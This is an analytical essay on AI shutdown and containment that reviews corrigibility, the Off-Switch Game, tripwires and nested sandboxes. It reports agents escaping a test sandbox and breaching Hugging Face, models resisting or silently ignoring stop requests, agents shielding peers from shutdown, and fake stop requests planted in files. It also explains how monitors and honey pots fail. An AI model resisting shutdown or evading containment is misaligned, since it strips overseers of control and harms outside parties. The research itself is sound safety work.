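One formal argument is that an AI ordered to "Disobey!" can't comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This paradox shows that no agent, human or AI, can carry out every conceivable order, but a fail-safe only needs the system to respond to a few, such as "stop".

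Yampolskiy generalises from this with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car could stop in the middle of a highway, pull over at the first safe place, or drive to a rest stop because it guesses she needs one. It could also ignore her orders and take her to the gym for her own good. He argues that each of these gives up some safety or some control, so nobody can have both with complete certainty. That seems right for a general assistant, but most people would accept a car that pulls over at the first safe place, and the argument doesn't show that the remaining risk is large.

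Another argument is that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This may rule out predicting every decision, but containment requires much less. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves, yet she knows that each of the champion's bishops will stay on squares of one colour. Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance.

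His use of Rice's theorem depends on an estimate of who will build the first general AI. He grants that safety researchers could avoid the theorem by designing a system with the properties they want, but doubts that they will build one first. A leading machine learning conference attracts more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there may attract 100, or about 1 percent. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive, he gives them at most a 9 percent chance of being first. Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build a system, and a trained network isn't a random draw from all possible programs. The more relevant worry is that nobody knows how to prove much about a large trained network, even when its developers care about safety.

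*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* also argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave unpredictably. CSER's distinction between what a system could run and what it will run applies here too.

Yampolskiy's inductive argument is more persuasive. AI systems have failed many times, security systems regularly turn out to have flaws, and there is no good example of a less intelligent agent keeping control of a more intelligent one indefinitely. Babies get their parents to look after them, but he points out that babies aren't in charge. He predicts that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail.

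Saying that security will "eventually" fail omits the failure rate, which an operator needs to know. A barrier with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has about a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. Yampolskiy tells anyone whose security has not failed to wait longer, and no period of success could refute that. He would reply that with an existential risk, one failure may be enough. As in Turchin's calculation, the failure rate would also depend on the system's capability.

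In the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt uses Yampolskiy's paper to argue for halting AI development. Yampolskiy doesn't conclude that safety work is useless, and told Hunt that it might raise the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, only good enough or not good enough. The dependence argument uses the same standard, which the impossibility proofs don't rule out meeting because they only rule out perfection.

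### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, containment failed at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to the halting problem. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents got around the isolation, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of the activity.

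The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some agents looked for answers on other companies' systems. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Much of the evidence points to poor configuration and a slow response. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers or monitored the models' written reasoning during these tests. It later measured the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test and found that ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software could reduce it more than 100-fold. The company also missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security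 problem on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. They closed some of the gaps, and testing resumed. By July 8 agents were back on the internet, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company failed to act on several signs.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved the monitors it used in its review after learning what the agents had done. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so the account of the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

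There is also evidence that OpenAI misjudged the agents' capability. It had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found and combined flaws that nobody knew about. The sandbox was meant to contain agents working separately, but these agents pooled their work, and OpenAI believes that together they could do far more than any one of them alone. An accurate measurement of a single agent would therefore have understated the capability that the sandbox had to contain.

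Both explanations are right, but the failure to act on evidence seems more serious. By late May, OpenAI had observed agents getting past its restrictions. This set a lower bound on their capability that was high enough to show the containment was inadequate, so the company didn't need an upper bound to know that it should stop and rebuild. Better settings might also have prevented this breach without stronger containment, since the factor of 100 measures a change in propensity, not capability.

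The incident also shows a circular problem that better monitoring doesn't remove. Testers have to contain a system while they run it to learn what it can do, but how strong the containment must be depends on what they find. They can partly avoid this problem by starting with few tools and little access, by building for a much more capable system than they expect, or by putting one sandbox inside another, as Conitzer suggests. OpenAI now aims to design its research systems so that a single breach doesn't give agents access to the internet. Even so, someone has to decide how many barriers are enough before anyone knows what the system can do.

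## Designing systems that accept being shut down

If a system doesn't resist shutdown, its operators could stop it with an ordinary button, even if it could easily disable the button or talk them out of pressing it. Shutdown of this kind would be an exception to premise 1 of the dependence argument, which holds that shutdown works only below some level of capability. But the designers would have to make the system willing to stop, and then find out whether it stays willing.

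### Corrigibility

In 2015 Nate Soares and three co-authors gave such systems the name "corrigible". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. A corrigible system:

1. tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
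4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

The fourth condition matters most for systems that rewrite themselves or build successors, because the new version might not accept being shut down even if the old one did.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks only for a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the competence requirement, a program that did nothing would qualify. Thorstad drops the ban on causing the press because he sees nothing wrong with a system that encourages its operators to stop it before it does great harm. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025) and propose systems with the goal of being shut down.

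A system can't pursue its goal once it is off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. Soares and his co-authors tried to adjust a system's goals so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes their best result as a system that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a system has no reason to fight its operators or to keep the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a way to give a system a reason to keep its switch working.

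### The Off-Switch Game

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act without consulting the human, it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is.

Let an action be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and let switching off be worth 0. On average, the robot's choices are worth:

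- Act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for a human who never errs: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the robot learns from the human's choice whether the action is good, and free information can't lower the expected value of a decision.

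The robot gains by waiting only if the human's choice whether to switch it off depends on the action's value. If a random event, such as a lightning strike, triggered the switch, waiting would give the robot no information about that value.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the human errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

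Acting at once is still worth 4, so it is the better choice once e exceeds one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but in their model the robot still stops deferring if the human is unreliable enough. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

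The limit of one third also depends on how sure the robot is that the action is good. If the robot assigns this a probability p, and p is high enough that acting is better than switching off, it stops deferring once e exceeds 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% |
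| 0.9 | 7 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 0.2% |

A robot that is 99 percent sure will bypass an overseer who errs more than about one time in fifty. So a system can become less deferential as it comes to know more than its overseer, unless her judgment improves just as fast. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of the action's value does best by waiting only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a system with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to an error-prone human.

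The robot's choice depends on its confidence, so a robot that is 99 percent sure will make the same choice whether it is right or wrong. Even if a system that really does know better ought to act, as the car should, people still need a fail-safe for when the robot is wrong.

Designers could try to keep the robot uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, because a robot that is more doubtful than its evidence warrants chooses worse actions. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a general AI would. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Designers would still have to estimate these statistics for a real system and its overseers.

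*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot may have reason to avoid shutdown even by a perfectly rational human if it knows things that she doesn't. For example, a robot might propose to delete some files. Half the time it has checked them and knows that deletion is worth +10. The other half it hasn't checked, and deletion is worth +10 if the human has a backup and −20 if she doesn't. She can't tell whether it has checked. If she has no backup and the robot always waits for her decision, deletion is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 on average, so she rightly switches the robot off. The robot therefore does better by deleting without asking whenever it has checked. It could avoid this by showing her its evidence, but only if she can understand it, which becomes harder as the robot's abilities outgrow hers.

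The philosopher Sven Neth raises two further objections in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025). An AI system might not value learning, and even one that does might not learn what people actually prefer. The theorem about free information holds for an agent that maximises expected utility and expects to revise its beliefs sensibly. An agent that reasons in some other way may prefer not to know. And if a robot expects the human's decision to mislead it about her preferences, it has less reason to wait for that decision. These objections don't show that real systems will refuse to defer, but they do show that uncertainty alone won't guarantee deference. A designer would have to check how the system reasons as well as what it is unsure about.

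Rewarding a system directly for keeping its overseer, instead of relying on uncertainty, has a similar problem of scale. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) models a learning agent, the "child", that earns a reward for care as well as rewards for itself. Its supervisor, the "mother", can interrupt its rewards. In the paper's training world, the child does better by switching the mother off unless the reward for care is at least 82 percent of the reward it earns for itself. If a more capable child could earn ten times as much for itself, the reward for care would have to be ten times larger.

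### Thornley's theorem and his proposal

Thornley's analysis doesn't assume that the system is trying to serve anyone. He considers an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, make the press less likely, or make it more likely. His theorem rests on six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
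- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It doesn't mind a shift of probability between outcomes it is indifferent about.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. Suppose staying on is worth 8 to an agent, shutdown is worth 3, and the chance of a press is 50 percent if the agent does nothing. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 5.5. If the agent can cut the chance to 10 percent, the expected value rises to 7.5, so it interferes. Even if staying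 on were worth only 3.01, the agent would still interfere, provided that doing so had no downside.

The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes, and a small improvement to either one is enough to break ordinary indifference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between stopping now with three coins and running on to collect five. If someone adds a sixth coin to the longer run, the agent prefers it to the five-coin run, and so by transitivity to stopping with three. It now has a reason to prevent its shutdown. Thornley proposes an agent whose preferences have a gap. It prefers more coins among runs of the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths, even if a sixth coin is added to the longer one.

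*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects this approach with the Off-Switch Game. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a system assists a person whose preferences it has to learn, and argues that safety requires both uncertainty and incomplete preferences.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents to have such gaps, in work that Thorstad describes. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The researchers reward them for choosing unpredictably between short and long games, and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever game they get. They measure the first property, Neutrality, as:

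−Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l), summed over the possible lengths l

With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each length equally often scores 1, the maximum. One that chooses the longer game 90 percent of the time scores 0.47. The second measure, Usefulness, is the share of the obtainable coins that the agent collects, given the length of the game. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. The hope is that a system with no preference about how long it runs won't make an effort to change it, though agents that collect coins on a grid are much simpler than a general AI system with internet access.

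### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as these researchers suggest. He focuses on the claim that matters to arguments for existential risk, that it is hard to build a competent system that would stop when asked in situations where continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe. He thinks the usual arguments for this claim leave out premises they need.

One argument is that self-preservation helps with almost any goal, so almost any capable system will pursue it. Thorstad replies that a system may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, can count against self-preservation. A catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals a system might have, so concluding that the system would resist shutdown just before one requires assumptions about its goals and how it weighs them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises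 a well-known set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues on similar grounds. It argues that learning how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values doesn't reveal much about how it will behave with the values it has.

Thorstad objects to Thornley's theorem by distinguishing what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers after someone asks it to stop. For example, his dog wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, so a system that cares about the consequences should become more willing to stop. And a system that respects people's wishes will care whether it interferes with the shutdown button after a request, which violates Thornley's sixth assumption.

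Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't predict catastrophe. But he is asking whether others have shown that resistance is likely. Someone who relies on a shutdown button needs reason to think resistance is unlikely, and a gap in the argument that it is likely doesn't provide one.

His replies also depend on the system's respect for human preferences. A fail-safe has to work when something has gone wrong, including when training has failed to give the system that respect. If willingness to stop comes from the same good values that make the system safe to run, a system that lacks those values will tend to be both unsafe and unwilling to stop. Thornley's design has the advantage here because it tries to secure shutdown without relying on the system's other values, although training could also fail to produce the gap in preferences.

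Thorstad's second criticism is that such designs sacrifice too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect at most one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An agent that always extends the game collects 100 coins, while a perfectly neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 50.5. Both get the maximum score for Usefulness, because that measure only compares each agent's result with the best possible result for the game length it got. The neutral agent's loss has no upper limit, since the long game could hold any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thorstad accepts that safety justifies some loss of performance, but he thinks developers should first establish how much agents resist shutdown.

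This drawback may matter less in ordinary use than the coin example suggests, because operators normally decide how long a system runs and lose little if it has no preference about this. It would matter more for systems that have to keep themselves running, such as a robot that should avoid falling down the stairs.

### Experiments on shutdown resistance

How much current models resist shutdown depends heavily on the instructions researchers give them. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in roughly nine runs out of ten. An instruction to allow the shutdown almost eliminated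 the behaviour in o3 and GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in about seven runs out of ten. Grok 4 complied almost every time only when the instruction took priority over everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were unclear, since the models had also been asked to finish the problems. In their follow-up, also described by Thorstad, they told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by requesting the next task. The models stopped resisting, even when told that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and install a more capable replacement. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after being told this, so confusion is the better explanation of the original result.

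That is reassuring about the models' motives, but less so about the off switch, because an operator in an emergency may have no time to word a request carefully or explain it. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez also notes that models in Schlatter's study resisted more when the permission to shut them down appeared in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it appeared in the user's message. This is surprising, because developers normally have more authority than users.

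Perez also lists the weaknesses of shutdown experiments in general. The dilemmas are artificial, models often suspect a test, and nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in real use. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) address some of these weaknesses in *ShutdownMod*. They cut short a record of an AI agent at work, insert a request to stop, and see what a model does next. The records come from two sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real sessions between developers and coding agents. Other AI models, acting as judges, found the tests built from real sessions harder to recognise as tests.

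Models also need a way to verify that a request is genuine. Otherwise, someone could sabotage an agent by hiding a fake request in a web page or file. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature from a trusted operator. In 63,000 trials with seven models, agents failed to comply with 0.8 percent of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent in the developer sessions.

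The researchers also ran a smaller set of trials without the signature check, and another in which they planted fake requests in files and query results that the agent read. These are the figures for Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a planted fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
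| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models that obeyed real requests most reliably also tended to obey fake ones. Fable 5 rarely obeyed fake requests but ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests. With the check, it ignored almost none. Much of the apparent resistance to unsigned requests may therefore be sensible caution about where a message came from. The signature check, an ordinary piece of engineering, greatly reduced non-compliance without any change to the models or their values.

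It didn't eliminate non-compliance. In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave the unfinished task as their reason. When told to stop because its budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues warn that such statements don't establish a model's real motive. In most failures on the two sets of test tasks, the agent issued its next command without openly refusing to stop, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

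These trials concern a model's own shutdown. In September 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published a study of whether agents also protect one another from shutdown. According to Financial Express, they tested 17 models and found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 percent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs. Interference was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. An explicit ban reduced interference but did not eliminate it.

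etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that the agents had been asked only to explore their surroundings and had no task that a shutdown would interrupt, so unfinished work can't explain this result. Having nothing else to do may have contributed, because giving the agents an unrelated task stopped the interference almost completely. Presenting shutdown as routine also reduced it considerably, and agents were less protective of a stranger than of a partner. A busy agent in a company where agents start and stop all day might therefore interfere much less often than the headline's 38.3 percent. The experiment took place in a controlled environment and doesn't show that agents could defeat a well-designed switch.

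*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that the presence of another agent can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. Among four older models, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1 to 43 percent when the researchers mentioned a peer, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2 to 83 percent. A developer who tested either model without mentioning a peer would have concluded that it almost never resists shutdown. OpenAI's sandbox in the Hugging Face incident was meant for agents working separately, and a shutdown test on a single agent likewise fails to account for the effect of other agents.

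### Whether results on weaker systems carry over

All of these experiments used systems that people can switch off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that such results won't carry over to a system that people can't switch off. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes the time before AI could kill everyone from the time after. Researchers can run tests only in the first period, but the results have to hold in the second.

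They compare this with making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country. A cautious person might first make Bob the mock dictator of a town and see if he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and could still remove him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. A system that complies because it has no realistic alternative may behave very differently once it has one.

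Researchers could try to fool a system into believing it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system weak enough to be fooled differs from one that could actually take over, and that being told about a weapon is different from having built one. Researchers could also study the system's internal workings to predict what it would do, but the prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable. Nobody could test that theory on a system capable of taking over until such a system existed.

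A formal result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar supports a similar conclusion. They assume that training determines an agent's goals only for the situations it encountered in training, and that every set of goals consistent with that training is equally likely. When such an agent enters a new situation where shutdown is one option among many, some other option is better than shutdown under most of its possible goals, so it will probably avoid shutdown.

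Thorstad objects to the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because she has learned about theft in general. Current AI models also learn general concepts and often apply them correctly in new situations, so a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests in thousands of settings will probably honour them in the next one. Thorstad accepts that this generalisation is imperfect, and he supports including more shutdown requests in training.

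This is a good answer to Krakovna and Kramar, but only part of an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares. The albino snake is a new case of theft, but the person who leaves it alone has already had real opportunities to steal other things. A system that could defeat its operators for the first time would have had no such opportunities to defeat them before. Training might have taught it to honour shutdown requests, or to honour them only when it can't get away with refusing, and both would produce the same behaviour in every test before that point.

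Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is least persuasive where it treats the change as a single step, because systems acquire real opportunities to resist shutdown gradually. Long before any system can ignore a stop request permanently, a coding agent may be able to ignore one for a few seconds. Researchers can predict how each generation will use its opportunities and then check. A run of correct predictions would be some evidence about the next generation, but weaker evidence about the first system that could refuse permanently, which is also the one for which a mistake would do the most harm.

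The results so far don't show whether more capable models resist shutdown more or less. In Schlatter's experiment the most capable models resisted most. In Biyani and colleagues' trials with the signature check, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were among the most compliant, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model, did worst on Terminal-Bench. The two experiments differ too much to compare their rates directly. The strongest models in the second experiment may have complied because they were better trained, understood the request better, or were better at recognising a test.

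### Measuring propensity instead of capability

If operators rely on a system's willingness to shut down, they need an upper bound on how often it would refuse to stop, rather than on what it can do. Refusal is easier to measure in one respect. Capability tests establish only a lower bound on what a system can do, but if it stops on request in enough tests, operators can put an upper bound on how often it would refuse in similar circumstances.

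In the developer sessions, for example, four of the seven models each complied in all 3,000 trials. If the trials were independent, that result would put each model's refusal rate below 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. They weren't fully independent, because the researchers drew 60 trials from each of 50 sessions. If all the trials from a session would have gone the same way, each model has only 50 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 6 percent.

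The words "in similar circumstances" matter more than the arithmetic. A peer, an unsigned message or a badly worded instruction has changed the measured rate by tens of percentage points, and nobody can list all the circumstances a general system will meet. The distribution of refusals also matters. If a system ignores one request in a thousand at random, its operators can send the request again, but that won't help if the system ignores the one request that would end a plan it is trying to complete. The average rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

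Capability also affects how reliable these measurements are. A more capable system is better at recognising tests, may have better grounds for trusting its own judgment over its overseer's, and has more opportunities that no test could safely offer. A low measured rate of refusal is therefore most trustworthy for systems that could not do much by refusing. For more capable systems, the developer would need evidence about why the system complies, which behavioural tests can't provide on their own.

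## Shutdown triggered by the system's own capability

Steam lifted the weight on Papin's safety valve directly, so the valve needed no pressure gauge. A fail-safe for AI could work similarly if the abilities that made a system dangerous also caused it to shut down. Operators wouldn't have to measure those abilities first, and a more capable system would be more likely to trigger the shutdown.

### Tripwires

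A tripwire monitors an AI system for signs of danger and automatically shuts it down if it detects any. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, operators test the system without its knowledge and stop it if its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its reasoning crosses some boundary. Operators can also set up a honey pot, an opportunity to misbehave that would tempt a system with bad aims. For example, they could leave a file that seems to contain an administrator's password and shut down any system that opens it.

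The designer of a tripwire has to know what to watch for. An alarm on the password file won't catch a system that doesn't need the password. Conitzer adds that operators may not know how to look for danger either, especially if the system is trying to avoid detection. A honey pot also has to stay secret, which becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses "tripwire" differently, to mean a capability level that developers set in advance and test for. It suggests pairing these levels with "limit evals", the hardest tests of an ability that anyone could run in principle. In one such test, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Someone still has to run these tests and interpret a failure, so the dependence argument still applies to this kind of tripwire.

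### Changing the sign of the reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) suggests a tripwire that needs no explicit condition. It uses a model like Legg and Hutter's, in which idealised agents try to collect as much reward as possible. An agent dies when it receives no further observations. If the probabilities of all its possible next observations add up to 0.97, for example, the remaining 0.03 is its chance of dying.

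A dead agent receives no reward, so death has a value of 0. Suppose an agent's rewards range from 0 to 1 and it expects to receive 0.6 per step if it stays on. Since 0.6 is more than 0, it avoids death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying on is worth −0.4 per step and the agent prefers to die. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't normally change what an agent does, but it does here because the value of death stays at 0.

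Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as it has something worthwhile to do instead. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They suggest that the second kind of agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence.

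They call the proposal tentative. An agent that seeks its own destruction is itself a safety risk, and a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself is hard to design. Their results also concern agents that no computer could run, so practical systems may behave differently.

Another of their theorems concerns agents that have to learn how their environment works. Such an agent never observes its own death, so each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk. Suppose it initially thinks it equally likely that a shutdown switch works half the time and that it never works. After three presses with no effect, it will put the odds at 8 to 1 that the switch never works. An agent whose goal was to be off would then have reason to look for another method, so the switch has to work the first time.

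### A shutdown goal in an unfriendly environment

Goldstein and Robinson propose an AI system whose only final goal is to be shut down. It would operate in what they call an unfriendly environment, which prevents it from shutting down until it develops a dangerous ability. Designers worried about hacking can put the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack its codes. Designers worried about internet access can publish the shutdown procedure on a website. Designers can also order the system not to shut itself down, so that it can reach its goal only once it learns to disobey.

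The system does useful work because its operators offer to shut it down in exchange for completed tasks. If it can't open the safe, doing those tasks is its best way to get shut down.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. For example, a designer could define it as computing use below some threshold, and train the system by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. Shutdown also limits how far the system can go to make sure it has succeeded, because it can't take further precautions once it has shut down. By contrast, a system told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has done so, and may keep counting them and making spares.

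Goldstein and Robinson note that a system that expects only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently while it is off. They think a system that seeks permanent shutdown has less reason to do this. But it isn't clear what permanent shutdown would mean for a language model, since its developer keeps the weights and continually starts new copies. Goldstein and Robinson also warn that a system that regarded all its copies as part of itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none survived.

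*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) lists, among its conditions for a safe agent, that the agent should not try to get its own shutdown button pressed. Goldstein and Robinson's design breaks this condition. It may also fail to be corrigible, because a system that wants to shut down has a reason to stop people from replacing that goal. Goldstein and Robinson accept this because they think the system would be safe anyway.

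### Conitzer's two barriers

Conitzer's version uses two sandboxes, one inside the other. The system runs in the inner sandbox, which is just strong enough that its operators would start to worry if the system broke out. A simple, fast and reliable off switch sits between the two sandboxes. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it, although people still need to exchange messages with the system.

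The system's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to be useful. A weak system can't escape the inner sandbox, so it works on the task. A system that is stronger than expected escapes and shuts itself down.

For this to work, every ability that would worry the operators must give the system an easy way through the inner sandbox. Conitzer suggests a public website that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it. The system knows the address, so if it gains unrestricted access to the web, it can achieve its goal immediately. For manipulation, he suggests that the sandbox open when the system solves puzzles about what other people think and feel, which should be easier than manipulating a real person.

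Unlike a honey pot, these exits don't have to be secret. The designers tell the system about them, and a system with the intended goal has no reason to avoid them or hide its ability to use them. By contrast, OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to pass a test, so they would have had no reason to visit a shutdown website even after they reached the internet.

The button also has to actually turn the system off. Otherwise, Conitzer points out, the system might press it many times or gather resources to make sure that the press had worked. If the system's goal is only to press the button, it might find a way to do so without shutting down, and if its goal is only to be off, it might choose a destructive method. He therefore suggests giving it the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

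### The four assumptions and the theorem

Conitzer describes each AI system by its capability vector. He assumes that for every dangerous vector c there is a vector a, lower than c on every ability, such that:

- (a) a system with vector a, or any vector above it, can break out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) at some point, developers try out a system with a vector b between a and c, and finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful;
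- (c) the system with vector b does break out immediately and press the button;
- (d) the developers then immediately stop creating stronger systems.

His informal theorem is that, under these assumptions, developers will never create a system with a dangerous vector. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that developers do create a system with a dangerous vector c.
2. By (b), they must have finished evaluating a system with some vector b between a and c beforehand. By (a), that system was able to break out.
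3. By (c), it did break out and pressed the button.
4. By (d), the developers then stopped creating stronger systems, so they never created the one with vector c. This contradicts step 1.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Conitzer calls them rather strong and says he stated them to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof.

### An example with three abilities

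Suppose the designers are worried about a system's ability to attack software, persuade people, and acquire money or computing power. They rate each ability from 0 to 10. The inner sandbox has an exit for each ability, which opens at a rating of 5, and a system becomes dangerous when any rating reaches 8.

The developers start with a system rated (4, 2, 2), which can't use any exit and does its work. Their next system is rated (6, 3, 3), so it leaves through the software exit and shuts itself down. If they stop there, they never build the dangerous system rated (9, 4, 4).

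| System | Software attack | Persuasion | Acquiring resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4 | 2 | 2 | Stays inside and works |
| Next model, after a small step | 6 | 3 | 3 | Leaves and shuts itself down |
| Next model, after a large step | 9 | 4 | 4 | Is dangerous as soon as it runs |

If the developers go straight from the first model to the one rated (9, 4, 4), assumption (b) is false and the theorem no longer applies. The new model can use the software exit and may well press the button. But it may also be able to break out of the outer sandbox, and assumption (c) covers only the less capable system the developers skipped. So the operators would be relying on a dangerous system to choose the exit they intended.

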